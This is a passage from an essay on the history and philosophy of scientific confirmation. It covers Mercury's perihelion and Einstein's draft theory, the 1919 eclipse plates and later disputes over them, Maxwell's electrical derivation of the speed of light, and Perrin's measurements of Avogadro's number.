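Einstein had already calculated Mercury's advance from an earlier theory and got the wrong answer. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a preliminary version of general relativity, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. That June, Einstein worked on Mercury with his friend Michele Besso, an engineer. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times Mercury's whole advance, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a value for the sun's mass that was ten times too large, and their formula squared the mass. With the right mass, the theory gave 18 arcseconds.

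They looked for the missing 25 arcseconds in other effects, including the sun's rotation, but the rotation's effect was far too small and acted in the wrong direction. They published nothing. The Dutch physicist Johannes Droste reported the figure of 18 arcseconds in December 1914.

Einstein nevertheless kept working on the draft theory for two years. Janssen and Renn consider this rational, because an advance of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, but 18 left room for another cause to supply the rest. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, suggests a further reason. Einstein wanted his equations to hold for a rotating observer, and arithmetic errors led him to believe they did. He had used the same approximation for both problems, so his apparent success with rotation may have encouraged him to hope that the Mercury result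 could also be fixed. In September 1915 he found the mistake and told the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that the Mercury result must suffer from the same fault. In November he gave the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld three reasons for abandoning the draft, including the 18 arcseconds.

The main difference was that in the draft theory, to a first approximation, the sun affected time but left space flat, while in the final theory it also curves space. The predicted advance grows by a factor of 12/5, from 18 arcseconds to 43.

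This history slightly weakens the case for calling Mercury an untouched test, because the residual had helped Einstein reject one theory. But knowing that 18 arcseconds per century was wrong did not tell him how to write equations that give 43. He found the final ones by looking for equations that kept the same form in every coordinate system, conserved energy and momentum, and reduced to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The match would mean little if he had tried dozens of theories and kept the one that fitted, but the surviving manuscript has calculations for only two others, the draft theory and a rival by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which also failed.

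### From half the bending to all of it

The simplest estimate of how much the sun bends light assumes that light falls like any other body. For a ray that grazes the sun, whose radius R is 696,000 km, the total sideways pull along the path equals the pull at the sun's surface, GM/R², acting for 2R/c, the time light takes to cross the sun's diameter. This gives the ray a sideways speed of 2GM/(cR). Dividing that by its forward speed, c, gives an angle of 2GM/(c²R), or about 0.87 arcseconds.

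Einstein reached the same formula in 1911 by a different argument. He had inferred from the equality of the two masses that clocks run slower near the sun. To a distant observer, light must then also travel more slowly there, so a passing light wave lags on the side nearer the sun and turns towards it. He published the figure as 0.83 arcseconds, using slightly different measurements. This argument leaves out the curvature of space, which adds the same amount again. The full angle in general relativity is 4GM/(c²R). With GM/c² = 1.477 km and R = 696,000 km, this is 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.75 arcseconds, about the width of a small coin seen from 2.4 km away. The change that raised Mercury's advance from 18 arcseconds to 43 also doubled the bending of light.

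Astronomers could have refuted the lower figure before Einstein replaced it. Observatories tried to test light-bending at the eclipses of 1912, 1914 and 1918, but none published a result (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020, *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*). Freundlich travelled to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out between Germany and Russia, and the Russians interned him. A good measurement would have shown about twice the bending that Einstein then expected. He would have had to correct his theory afterwards, and his 1915 figure of 1.75 arcseconds might have looked like an adjustment to fit the data. By Worrall's test the measurement would still have counted fully as evidence, since nothing in the final equations could be adjusted to fit it, but people who could not follow the mathematics would have had to take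 Einstein's word for that.

### The plates of 1919

During the total solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, the sun appeared among the Hyades, a star cluster with unusually many bright stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, had pointed out this opportunity to measure the bending of starlight two years earlier. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson of the Greenwich observatory went to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, a wide-field instrument called an astrograph and a smaller one with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington of Cambridge and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham took another astrograph to Principe, an island off West Africa.

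Both teams photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun on glass plates and later compared these with night-time plates of the same stars. The stars' shifts on the plates were about a hundredth of a millimetre, which astronomers could measure routinely. Changes of scale were harder to allow for. If a telescope's focus changes, the whole picture can expand slightly, moving the stars outward much as the bending of their light would. But a change of scale moves the outermost stars most, while the bending moves the innermost stars most, so astronomers can separate the two effects if they have enough stars.

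The table shows the deflection of light at the sun's edge measured with each telescope. General relativity predicted 1.75 arcseconds, and the earlier argument predicted 0.87. The 1919 errors are standard deviations, converted by Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody. The later figures come from Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), which describes how the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates for the centenary of Einstein's birth.

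| Telescope | Plates used | Result in 1919 (arcseconds) | Remeasurement, published 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrograph | 16 | 0.93, no error stated | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The Sobral astrograph favoured the smaller bending, and the astronomers set its result aside. Its focus had changed during the eclipse, probably because the sun heated the mirror that fed it light, and had recovered by the evening. The report on the expeditions printed two values from its plates, 0.93 arcseconds if the scale had changed along with the focus and 1.52 if the heat had only blurred the images.

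In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these plates were about as good as the ones from Principe, and that bias had affected how Eddington treated the evidence. Eddington did believe in the theory, and as a pacifist he hoped that a British confirmation of a German's theory would help reconcile scientists after the war. Later books repeated the charge in stronger terms, and some readers came to think he had faked the result.

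Letters in the archives contradict much of this. Kennefick shows that the Greenwich team measured the Sobral plates without Eddington, who learned the results by post, and that it was almost certainly Dyson who rejected the astrograph data. Dyson was sceptical of relativity and wrote afterwards that the result was "contrary to my expectations". In a draft of the report he averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes, which gave 1.83, close to Einstein's figure. Eddington objected, partly because averaging made the result "come so near the truth".

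Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also found a statistical mistake in the accusation. Earman and Glymour had treated the scatter among the Sobral astrograph's plates, 0.48 arcseconds, as the full uncertainty of its result. They compared it with the 0.45 for Principe, which includes an allowance for errors common to all the plates. The scatter at Principe was only 0.22. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody put the uncertainty of the Sobral astrograph at 0.9 or more. The weighted average of all three telescopes is then 1.90 ± 0.16, and leaving out the astrograph gives 1.93 ± 0.17, so discarding its plates made almost no difference. Even with the 0.48 that Earman and Glymour used, the average of all three is 1.82, which is closer to Einstein's value than either of those averages.

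The remeasurement is the best answer to the charge, because it does not depend on anybody's motives. In 1919 the Greenwich team measured the astrograph plates in one direction only, which made the scale hard to determine. Remeasured in both directions with a modern machine, the same plates gave 1.55 arcseconds, close to the alternative figure that Dyson had printed. The result is still weak, two standard deviations from the smaller bending, but it no longer disagrees with the result from the 4-inch telescope. Together the two give 1.87 ± 0.13 arcseconds.

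Bayes factors measure how strongly each telescope's 1919 results favoured one prediction over the other. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Principe plates favour the full bending over the half by about 4 to 1, and the discarded plates, with an error of 0.9 arcseconds, favour the half by about 1.5 to 1. The 4-inch telescope favours the full bending by tens of millions to one. That last figure is unreliable because it assumes that the telescope had no unsuspected fault. If the true error was twice the stated one, the factor falls to about 95. This is still strong evidence, but nearly all of it comes from seven plates taken with one instrument. Dyson wanted the observations repeated, and astronomers who observed the eclipse of September 1922 from Australia confirmed the result.

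Earman and Glymour also objected that Eddington had allowed for only three outcomes: no bending, half the bending that general relativity predicted, or the full amount. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains that he and Dyson credited the half value to Newton, although Einstein had also predicted it earlier. Crediting Newton made the test a dramatic contest. An unknown theory that predicted 2 arcseconds would have passed the test just as well, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that nobody at the time had a well-founded theory that gave a fourth value.

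### Measurements since

Measurements from eclipse photographs never became much more precise. A team from the University of Texas measured a bending of 1.66 ± 0.19 arcseconds in the early 1970s. Radio telescopes did far better, because they can track distant radio sources close to the sun without waiting for an eclipse. In 2004 S. S. Shapiro and colleagues used twenty years of these observations and reported a bending of 0.9999 ± 0.0002 times Einstein's value.

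Ryan Park and colleagues measured Mercury's total advance using radio signals from the MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited the planet from 2011 to 2015. Their 2017 result, 575.3100 ± 0.0015 arcseconds a century, agrees with the sum of the other planets' effects, the 42.98 from general relativity and some tiny corrections. One of those corrections is for the sun's slight flattening. In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the sun was flattened enough to cause about 3 of the 43 arcseconds by ordinary Newtonian gravity, which would have spoiled the agreement with general relativity. Later measurements reduced that share to about 0.03 arcseconds.

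The two effects test different parts of the theory. Physicists compare a wide family of theories of gravity using two numbers: γ, which measures how much space curvature a mass produces, and β, which measures how far the effects of gravity depart from simple addition. In general relativity, both equal exactly 1. The bending of light is 1.75 arcseconds times (1 + γ)/2, so it depends only on γ. MathPages gives Mercury's advance as 43 arcseconds times (2 − β + 2γ)/3, so once γ is known from the bending of light, Mercury's orbit can be used to find β. Spacecraft data now put both numbers within a few parts in 100,000 of 1.

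### Can an old fact support a new theory?

Glymour raised a puzzle about Mercury in the same year that he criticized the eclipse evidence. By Bayes' rule, learning evidence *e* changes the probability of a theory T from P(T) to P(T) × P(*e* given T) / P(*e*). But Einstein already knew about Mercury's residual when he completed the theory, so for him P(*e*) and P(*e* given T) were both 1. The probability of the theory then stays the same, and the 43 arcseconds gives it no support. Glymour thought this was absurd and counted it against Bayesianism.

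The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied that physicists learned in 1915 that Einstein's theory implied what astronomers had already measured, and that this raised their confidence in the theory. It certainly raised Einstein's confidence, and he later said the result had given him heart palpitations. Weinstein finds the reply reasonable but thinks the problem remains. One difficulty is that the reply ties the evidence to a moment of discovery. A student today who learns the theory and its consequence for Mercury together makes no such discovery, yet has as much reason as Einstein had to be impressed.

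*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that there was never a real problem, because the evidence depends on how probable the residual is under general relativity compared with its rivals, and that ratio is the same before and after anyone measures it. This seems the better answer, though it still requires an estimate of how often a false theory would have given about 43. The failed theories offer some guidance, since able physicists built them for other reasons and none gave 43. Newton's law without hidden matter gave 0. In 1908 Henri Poincaré reported that a law modelled on electromagnetism gave 14, and that Hendrik Lorentz's theory of relativity gave 7. Einstein's draft theory gave 18.

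Anyone who started from Mercury's known residual could easily reproduce it. In 1898 Paul Gerber used the residual to calculate the speed of gravity and got the speed of light, but Einstein later dismissed his reasoning as incoherent. Hidden matter could also have matched almost any residual. In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) explains why this flexibility weakens the support for a theory. A model with adjustable quantities spreads its probability over many possible results, so it gives little to the one that occurred. Costa also claims that nothing permissible could have saved Newton's law. This is right today but too strong for 1915, when some astronomers still took Seeliger's dust seriously, although Freundlich had argued against it that February.

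Physicists treated Mercury's orbit as strong evidence even though the anomaly was already known. In *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, Brush (1999) found that theoretical physicists gave it heavy weight alongside the bending of light, though the eclipse drew public attention and forced physicists in general to take the theory seriously. Both results came from a quantitative law with nothing left to adjust, and the measurements were about equally precise, with errors of roughly a tenth. If a false theory were equally likely to give any value from zero to twice Einstein's, it would match either measurement about one time in ten. The two results are therefore about equally strong evidence against a rival theory that nobody had yet thought of. The Mercury prediction could easily have failed too, as the 1913 figure of 18 arcseconds per century shows, but the risk was in the calculation because the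 observation had already been made.

The data and assumptions behind the Mercury result were also more secure. Le Verrier and Newcomb had derived the residual from many observations over a long period, using well-tested planetary masses, while the eclipse result depended on a few photographic plates and an uncertain scale. Neither man could have been hoping for Einstein's number, since both did their work before his theory existed. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that in a true prediction the theorist does not know the result, but the experimenter knows what the theorist expects. The physicist Dennis Sciama suspected that this knowledge had made the published eclipse results agree better than they should have.

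The eclipse had the advantage that people could see, without understanding the equations, that Einstein had not built his theory to fit it. A physicist had to work through the derivation to judge that the 43 arcseconds for Mercury had come out without any adjustment. This may be why theorists valued Mercury so highly, while the public heard mainly about the eclipse.

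## Maxwell's speed of light from electrical measurements

In 1861 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell calculated how fast a wave should travel through the medium that he thought carried electric and magnetic forces. The one measured number he needed came from an experiment with a charged jar and a magnetic needle, and the speed he calculated was close to the speed of light. Like Mercury's orbit, the speed of light was known before the theory. But it was known from optics, so the match was consilience, an agreement between methods that were unlikely to share an error.

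### Why the ratio of two units is a speed

Physicists could measure electric charge in two ways. The electrostatic way uses the force between charges at rest. One unit is the charge that repels an equal charge with one unit of force at one unit of distance. The electromagnetic way uses the force between currents. Parallel wires attract each other when their currents flow in the same direction, and the strength of the attraction defines a unit of current. The unit of charge is the amount this current carries past a point in one second.

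Maxwell's *On a Method of Making a Direct Comparison* (1868) explains how the electrostatic and electromagnetic units of charge are related. In electrostatic units, the force between two equal charges at rest is the charge squared divided by the distance squared, so charge has the units of distance × √force. In electromagnetic units, the force between two equal currents is the current squared times a ratio of two lengths. That ratio has no units, so current has the units of √force, and charge, which is current × time, has the units of time × √force. Dividing the first result by the second cancels √force and leaves distance divided by time. The number of electrostatic units in one electromagnetic unit, which Maxwell called *v*, is therefore a speed, and it is the same speed whatever units of length and time are used.

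The ratio is enormous because even a modest current carries charge that would exert a huge force if it were stationary. According to Merz (1906), Michael Faraday made rough estimates of the relation in 1833 and 1834. Heinrich Buff later calculated that the charge needed to release one milligram of hydrogen from water would fill 45,480 Leyden jars (metal-coated glass jars that store charge), each nearly half a metre tall.

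### The jar and the needle

Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch published the first accurate measurement of the ratio in 1856. They had to measure the same charge in both ways. A torsion balance measures the force between small charged balls by the twist of a wire, and a charge large enough to swing a magnetic needle was far too large for it, so they divided the charge.

Kohlrausch and Weber (1857) describe in *Electrodynamic Measurements in Particular Attributing Mechanical Units to Measures of Current Intensity* how they measured the charge in a Leyden jar. They charged the jar and touched its knob with a large insulated ball, which earlier trials had shown takes 0.03276 times the charge that stays in the jar. They then touched this ball to a smaller one in the torsion balance, and the smaller ball shared its charge with another of the same size. They found the pair's charge from the twist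 needed to hold the two balls at a set distance, and used it to calculate the charge in the jar.

Three seconds after the large ball touched the jar, they discharged the jar through a coil of wire around a magnetic needle. The needle's swing gave the same charge in magnetic units. Long tubes of water in the circuit slowed the discharge enough to keep sparks from jumping between the turns of the coil, but the charge still passed before the needle moved noticeably. They also corrected for the charge that leaked into the air or soaked into the glass during the three seconds.

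Their result was 155,370,000 metres a second, which they thought was accurate to 1 or 2%. They believed that a current consists of positive and negative electricity flowing in opposite directions, and they had counted only the positive half. Counting the whole charge doubles the figure to 310,740,000 metres a second.

They did not connect this number with light. In Weber's law of force, the motion of two charges alters the force between them, and he wanted the speed at which this effect would cancel the static force. That speed is √2 times the ratio, about 439 million metres a second, which they noted was well above the speed of light.

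### From the ratio to a wave

Maxwell first reached his result with a mechanical model, which Longair (2015) describes in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*. Maxwell imagined all space as full of tiny spinning vortices, with small particles between them that acted like idle wheels. In a metal the particles could travel, and their motion was an electric current. In an insulator, or in empty space, they could only shift a little against an elastic resistance. An elastic medium carries waves, and when Maxwell calculated their speed from the medium's stiffness and density, he got *v*.

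The model was wrong, and Maxwell himself called the connection between particles and vortices "somewhat awkward" and did not claim that it existed in nature. Critics have also pointed to a convenient assumption about how strongly the vortex material resists a change of shape compared with a change of volume. Maxwell chose a ratio that made the speed exactly *v*, but a material more like jelly would have given *v*/√3, or about 179 million metres a second. However, he told the physicist William Thomson that he had worked out his equations before he suspected any connection with the speed of light. Even so, the model was adjustable enough that its agreement with the speed of light was weaker evidence than it looked.

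In 1865 Maxwell published *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, which reaches the same speed without vortices or idle wheels. He still used mechanical words such as "elasticity", but he asked readers to take them as "illustrative, not as explanatory". He gave the simplest version of the derivation in 1868. It concerns a flat wave that travels in a direction *z* through an insulator, with an electric force P and a magnetic force β that both point sideways, at right angles to each other. Four statements connect them:

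- A current produces a magnetic force around it. If *p* is the current through each unit of area, then dβ/d*z* = −4π*p*.
- A changing magnetic force produces an electric force, so dP/d*z* = −μ dβ/d*t*. Here μ is a magnetic property of the material, which equals 1 in air.
- An electric force slightly displaces the electricity in an insulator. The displacement *f* is proportional to the force, so P = *kf*, where *k* measures how strongly the insulator resists.
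- While the displacement is changing, it acts as a current, so *p* = d*f*/d*t*.

Combining them leaves an equation for the magnetic force alone:

d²β/d*t*² = (*k*/4πμ) d²β/d*z*²

This describes a wave that travels at the speed V = √(*k*/4πμ).

The value of *k* comes from the force between charges at rest. In Maxwell's theory, the force between two charges measured in electromagnetic units is *k*/4π times their product divided by the square of the distance. Converting the charges to electrostatic units multiplies each by *v*, so the same force is also *v*² times the product of their electromagnetic values divided by the square of the distance. Therefore *k* = 4π*v*², and in air V = *v*. This derivation doesn't require choosing a stiffness. Its weak point was the fourth statement, which Maxwell admitted in 1868 that nobody had tested directly.

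### How close the numbers were

Physicists had measured the speed of light in several ways. Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through a gap in a spinning toothed wheel to a distant mirror, and found how fast the wheel had to turn for the next tooth to block the light on its return. Léon Foucault bounced light off a rotating mirror and measured how far the mirror had turned while the light travelled a known distance and back. Astronomers could also calculate the speed from aberration, a small shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the earth's motion. Maxwell listed all three results in 1865, and the table adds the modern value.

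| Source of the speed of light | Metres a second | Weber and Kohlrausch's ratio, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fizeau, toothed wheel | 314,858,000 | 1.3% lower |
| Foucault, rotating mirror | 298,000,000 | 4.3% higher |
| Aberration of starlight | 308,000,000 | 0.9% higher |
| Modern value | 299,792,458 | 3.7% higher |

The speed calculated from electrical measurements fell within the range of the optical measurements, which differed from one another by nearly 6%. In his papers of 1861–62, Maxwell had compared it only with Fizeau's optical measurement. They matched closely partly by luck, because both values were too high, Fizeau's by 5%.

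Maxwell measured the ratio himself in 1868. He hung a metal disc opposite a fixed one and put a coil of wire behind each. A battery of up to 2,600 cells charged the discs, making them attract each other, while a current in the coils pushed them apart. He adjusted the distance until the forces balanced. He got 288,000,000 metres a second, which is 3.4% below Foucault's figure. He gave the "probable error" as about a sixth of 1%, but his result differs from the modern value by more than 20 times that much. The probable error reflected only how well his runs agreed with one another. His result also depended on the British Association's standard of electrical resistance, which differed from Weber's by 8.8%.

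Maxwell rejected five runs because touching the adjusting screw had added to the attraction. Including them would have lowered his result to about 284,000,000, so leaving them out moved it towards the speed of light. But he had noticed the fault during the experiments, and he did not calculate any results until all the experiments were finished. He suspected that Weber and Kohlrausch's figure was too high because the glass of a Leyden jar absorbs charge and releases it slowly, which makes the jar seem to hold more than it does.

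By 1868, the two electrical values differed by 8%, with Foucault's optical value between them. This agreement is much looser than what Jean Perrin later found among many methods of counting atoms, but the electrical and optical measurements had very few possible sources of error in common. Maxwell wrote of Weber and Kohlrausch's experiment, "The only use made of light in the experiment was to see the instruments." Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism. A leaking jar or an error in the mirror's speed could therefore have affected only one of the two kinds of measurement. The experiments shared only their standards of length and time, which physicists knew far more accurately than 1%.

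A rough calculation shows how likely the match was to arise by chance. If light had nothing to do with electricity, and the ratio could have been anything from a thousand to a billion metres a second, with each tenfold range equally likely, it would fall within 5% of the speed of light about once in 140 tries. The chance would rise to about 1 in 23 for somebody free to multiply the ratio by any of six simple factors, such as √2 or 2. The 1865 derivation fixed the factor, so the 1 in 140 estimate applies to it.

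### Others who had met the same speed

Gustav Kirchhoff and Weber had already separately calculated that an electrical disturbance travels along a wire with negligible resistance at the speed of light, as Assis (2000) explains in *The Meaning of the Constant c in Weber's Electrodynamics*. Kirchhoff published in 1857, but Weber's paper did not appear until 1864. Both used Weber's law, in which charges act on one another across a distance with no medium and no delay. Assis, who favours Weber's theory, compares this with Newton's calculation that a sound wave takes time to cross a room, even though Newton assumed that neighbouring particles of air act on each other at once.

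Kirchhoff and Weber did not conclude that light was electrical. Their result was about signals in wires, while Maxwell's waves could cross empty space. Both theories contained the same speed, so the speed alone was not evidence for one over the other. Maxwell's equations also allowed only sideways vibrations, which matched what physicists already knew about light from polarisation.

Other theories also predicted waves in space. In a paper he withdrew in 1858 and that was published only in 1867, Bernhard Riemann assumed that electric influence spreads at a finite speed, and found that this speed had to be close to that of light. Ludvig Lorenz reached a similar result in 1867. Maxwell objected that their assumptions would allow a perpetual motion machine. He argued that if two oppositely charged bodies joined by a rod moved in the direction of the rod, the one in front would pull the one behind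 more strongly than the one behind pulled it, and the pair would speed up forever. He thought that only a medium could prevent this. Physicists now regard Lorenz's equations as another way of writing Maxwell's, so the objection did not refute Lorenz.

### Glass, water and gold leaf

Maxwell's theory also gave predictions for materials, but these were much less successful. Light travels more slowly in glass than in air, by a factor equal to the refractive index of the glass. In the theory, the speed depends on *k* and μ. *k* also determines a material's electrical capacity relative to air, which is the factor by which a condenser holds more charge when the material replaces the air between its plates. Since μ is close to 1 in most transparent materials, this relative capacity should equal the square of the refractive index.

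Paraffin nearly fits Maxwell's prediction that the square of a material's refractive index equals its electrical capacity relative to air. In his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), he compared paraffin's refractive index of 1.422 with the 1.405 he expected from its capacity, and thought the gap too large to be experimental error. Ludwig Boltzmann found close agreement for several gases in the 1870s. Water is far off, because its capacity is about 80 times that of air, while the square of its refractive index is about 1.8. Water molecules have a positive and a negative side, and they turn to follow a steady electric force but cannot turn fast enough to follow light.

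Maxwell found a similar failure with gold. From the electrical resistance of gold leaf, he calculated that it should let through 10⁻⁵⁰ of the light falling on it. He measured the fraction as between a thousandth and a five-hundredth. Much of this light passed through holes and cracks, but enough came through the metal itself to look strongly green. He wrote that the result could not be reconciled with the theory unless the metal loses less energy when the electric force reverses as fast as it does in light, more than a million billion times a second.

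This explanation could be tested. It implied that metals should obey the theory better as the light's vibrations become slower, and in 1903 Ernst Hagen and Heinrich Rubens confirmed this for long-wavelength infrared light. Maxwell's mistake was to assume that a material responds to light as it does to a steady current or a slowly changing force. Nobody had tested this assumption, which holds for air but not for water or gold.

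### Hertz's waves

Maxwell died in 1879, before anyone had knowingly produced an electromagnetic wave by electrical means. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz did so in the late 1880s. He used an induction coil to make sparks jump between two metal spheres, and tiny sparks appeared in a small gap in a separate detector some distance away.

To find the speed, Hertz placed a reflecting sheet in the path of the waves. The reflected waves combined with the incoming ones into a fixed pattern of strong and weak points, and the spacing between them gave him the wavelength. He calculated the frequency from the electrical properties of the apparatus. Multiplying wavelength by frequency gave a speed that Longair describes as almost exactly that of light. The check was not fully independent, because Hertz had used electrical theory to get the frequency.

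Hertz then tested whether the waves behaved like light in other ways. Using waves about 30 centimetres long, roughly half a million times longer than those of visible light, he showed that they travel in straight lines, reflect and can be polarised. He showed that they also refract, using a prism of hard pitch, a material like asphalt, weighing about 600 kilograms. These tests did not depend on the calculated frequency. They also revealed a new phenomenon that might not have appeared, which the agreement of numbers had not done. A theory in which electric force crosses empty space instantly gave no reason to expect a pattern of waves in the air. Lorenz's theory did, so Hertz's results were better evidence for the waves than for the medium that Maxwell thought carried them.

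## Perrin's atoms: many routes to one number

Maxwell had two kinds of measurement that gave nearly the same speed. About fifty years later, the French physicist Jean Perrin collected thirteen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a mole of any substance. They used observations of resin grains under a microscope, the colour of the sky, the glow of a furnace and the decay of radium. The answers all lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

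### What people doubted about atoms

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of atoms with a weight of their own. This explained why elements combine in fixed proportions, but the theory had more unknown quantities than anyone could measure, a problem central to van Fraassen's (2008) account in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*. Water, for example, contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro suggested that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. This helped chemists choose between such formulas, but it still gave only ratios of weights.

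Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule, which is a substance's molecular weight in grams (about 2 grams for hydrogen, 18 for water and 32 for oxygen). According to Avogadro's hypothesis, N is the same for every substance. Scientists could use N to calculate other quantities. For example, the mass of a water molecule is 18 grams divided by N, and the charge on a hydrogen ion is the electric charge needed to release a gram of hydrogen from water, divided by N.

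By 1900 physicists had a rough value of N from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. The theory relates N to a gas's viscosity and to how far the gas departs from the simple gas laws under pressure. But the calculation treated molecules as hard spheres, and Perrin put its uncertainty at about 30%.

The kinetic theory also had a serious failure. It assumes that every independent way a molecule can move has the same average energy at a given temperature. For smooth, hard spheres, this implies that heating a gas at constant pressure takes 1.67 times as much heat as heating it at constant volume. Experiments on common gases gave 1.4, and Maxwell wrote in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Ludwig Boltzmann later found a model that gave the right figure, but only by ignoring vibrations that mechanics seemed to require.

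Some scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, preferred to describe nature in terms of energy, without atoms. Historians have often attributed this to a philosophical dislike of things nobody can see. Van Fraassen disagrees, because the energy theorists also postulated invisible quantities. In his view, both sides had to connect their quantities with measurements, and the atomists eventually did.

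### Grains as giant molecules

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that tiny particles in water jiggle constantly. Most physicists who heard of it likened it to dust moving in a sunbeam, until Louis Gouy ruled out the obvious causes in 1888. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, reports that the motion was as strong in a country basement at night as beside a busy street, and that Gouy could dim the light a thousandfold without changing it. Neighbouring particles moved independently, however close they came, so currents in the water could not be carrying them. The remaining explanation was that the water's molecules might be striking each small particle unevenly and pushing it about.

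Perrin wanted a quantitative test. Chemists already knew that dissolved molecules, large or small, exert pressure much as a gas does. In *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) asks whether this rule might hold at any size, so that a grain big enough to see would count as one enormous molecule.

If it does, grains in water should form an atmosphere. Air thins with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Equal climbs reduce its density by equal proportions, and it halves about every 6 km. Heavier molecules stay closer to the ground, so grains should do the same on a microscopic scale:

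ln(*n*₀/*n*) = N *V*(*D* − *d*)*gH* / (*RT*)

Here *n*₀ and *n* are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height *H* apart. Each grain has volume *V* and density *D*, the water has density *d*, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so *V*(*D* − *d*)*g* is the grain's weight in water. *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Everything except N is measurable.

Perrin needed grains of equal size. He made them from gamboge, a yellow resin, and sorted them in a centrifuge. After several months, a kilogram of resin yielded a few tenths of a gram of suitable grains. He could not count hundreds of moving grains at once, so he covered most of the microscope's field with a disc that had a pinhole in it. He then saw no more than five or six grains at a time, and he repeated the count thousands of times. With grains of radius 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre),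 the concentrations at four equally spaced levels were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. An exactly constant ratio would have given 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

The number of larger grains, made of a resin called mastic, fell by nearly half with every 6 micrometres of height. Air thins by the same proportion over 6 km, a billion times that distance, so the weight of such a grain in water is about a billion times that of an air molecule. Perrin's most careful series, with 17,000 gamboge grains, gave N = 6.8 × 10²³.

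The experiment could easily have had a different result. The grains might all have settled on the bottom, implying an infinite N, or spread evenly through the water, implying an N close to zero.

### Following one grain

Albert Einstein had derived a different prediction from the same hypothesis in 1905. Earlier observers had tried to measure the speed of a grain, but its path is so jagged that they saw only a smoothed version, and the energy they calculated was about 100,000 times too small. Einstein used the straight-line distance between a grain's positions at the start and end of an interval. Because the motion is random, this distance only doubles, on average, when the interval is four times as long. If *x*² is the average squared displacement along one horizontal direction in time *t*, then

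*x*² = *RTt* / (3π*a*ηN)

where *a* is the grain's radius and η is the viscosity of the liquid. The friction on the grain comes from Stokes's law, which says that a sphere moving slowly through a liquid meets a resistance of 6π*a*η times its speed.

The formula gives N from quantities that anyone with a good microscope could measure. Perrin followed grains of radius 0.367 micrometres for intervals of 30 seconds, and the root mean square of their horizontal displacements was 7.84 micrometres. The square of that is 61.5, and half of it belongs to each of the two horizontal directions, so *x*² is 30.7 square micrometres, or 3.07 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres. If the water was at 18 °C (291 degrees absolute), its viscosity was 0.00105 in standard units, and *R* is 8.32. Then

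N = (8.32 × 291 × 30) / (3π × 3.67 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.00105 × 3.07 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²³

At 20 °C water is about 5% less viscous than at 18 °C, and the same displacements give about 6.9 × 10²³. Because two degrees make that much difference, Perrin surrounded the slide with water to control its temperature in his best series, which gave 6.88 × 10²³. To avoid choosing slightly larger grains, which were easier to see, he always followed the first one to appear in the centre of the field.

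In 1908, before Perrin tested Einstein's formula, Victor Henri filmed Brownian grains in Paris and concluded that the formula did not fit them. According to Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Perrin's work on heights had already convinced him that molecules caused the motion, so he suspected that Einstein had made some unjustified assumption. Perrin tried the formula anyway, using grains whose size he knew exactly, and it worked. He never found out what had gone wrong in Henri's experiment. Across his later series, the mass of the grains varied by a factor of more than 15,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125, and N stayed near 7 × 10²³.

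Einstein's theory also predicted how fast the grains should turn. The average squared angle of rotation about one axis in time *t* is *RTt*/(4π*a*³ηN). A grain a micrometre wide turns about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second, too fast to follow, so Perrin grew spheres about 13 micrometres wide. Some had small flaws inside that showed which way they were facing. He floated them in a urea solution of the same density, because other solutions made them clump together. With N at 6.9 × 10²³, they should have turned about 14 degrees a minute, and he measured 14.5. He had not known even roughly how large the effect would be before he measured it. Solving the formula for N with his measurement gives 6.5 × 10²³.

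### The other routes

The table groups Perrin's thirteen values into six families and gives the main assumption behind each.

| Family | Value of N (× 10²³) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Grains in liquids | heights 6.83, displacement 6.88, rotation 6.5, diffusion 6.9 | grains have the same average energy as molecules |
| Friction in gases | 6.2 | molecules act like hard spheres |
| Scattered light | fluid near its critical point 7.5, blue of the sky 6.0 | molecules are scattered at random |
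| Heat radiation | 6.4 | Planck's formula |
| Charged droplets in air | 6.8 | a corrected form of Stokes's law |
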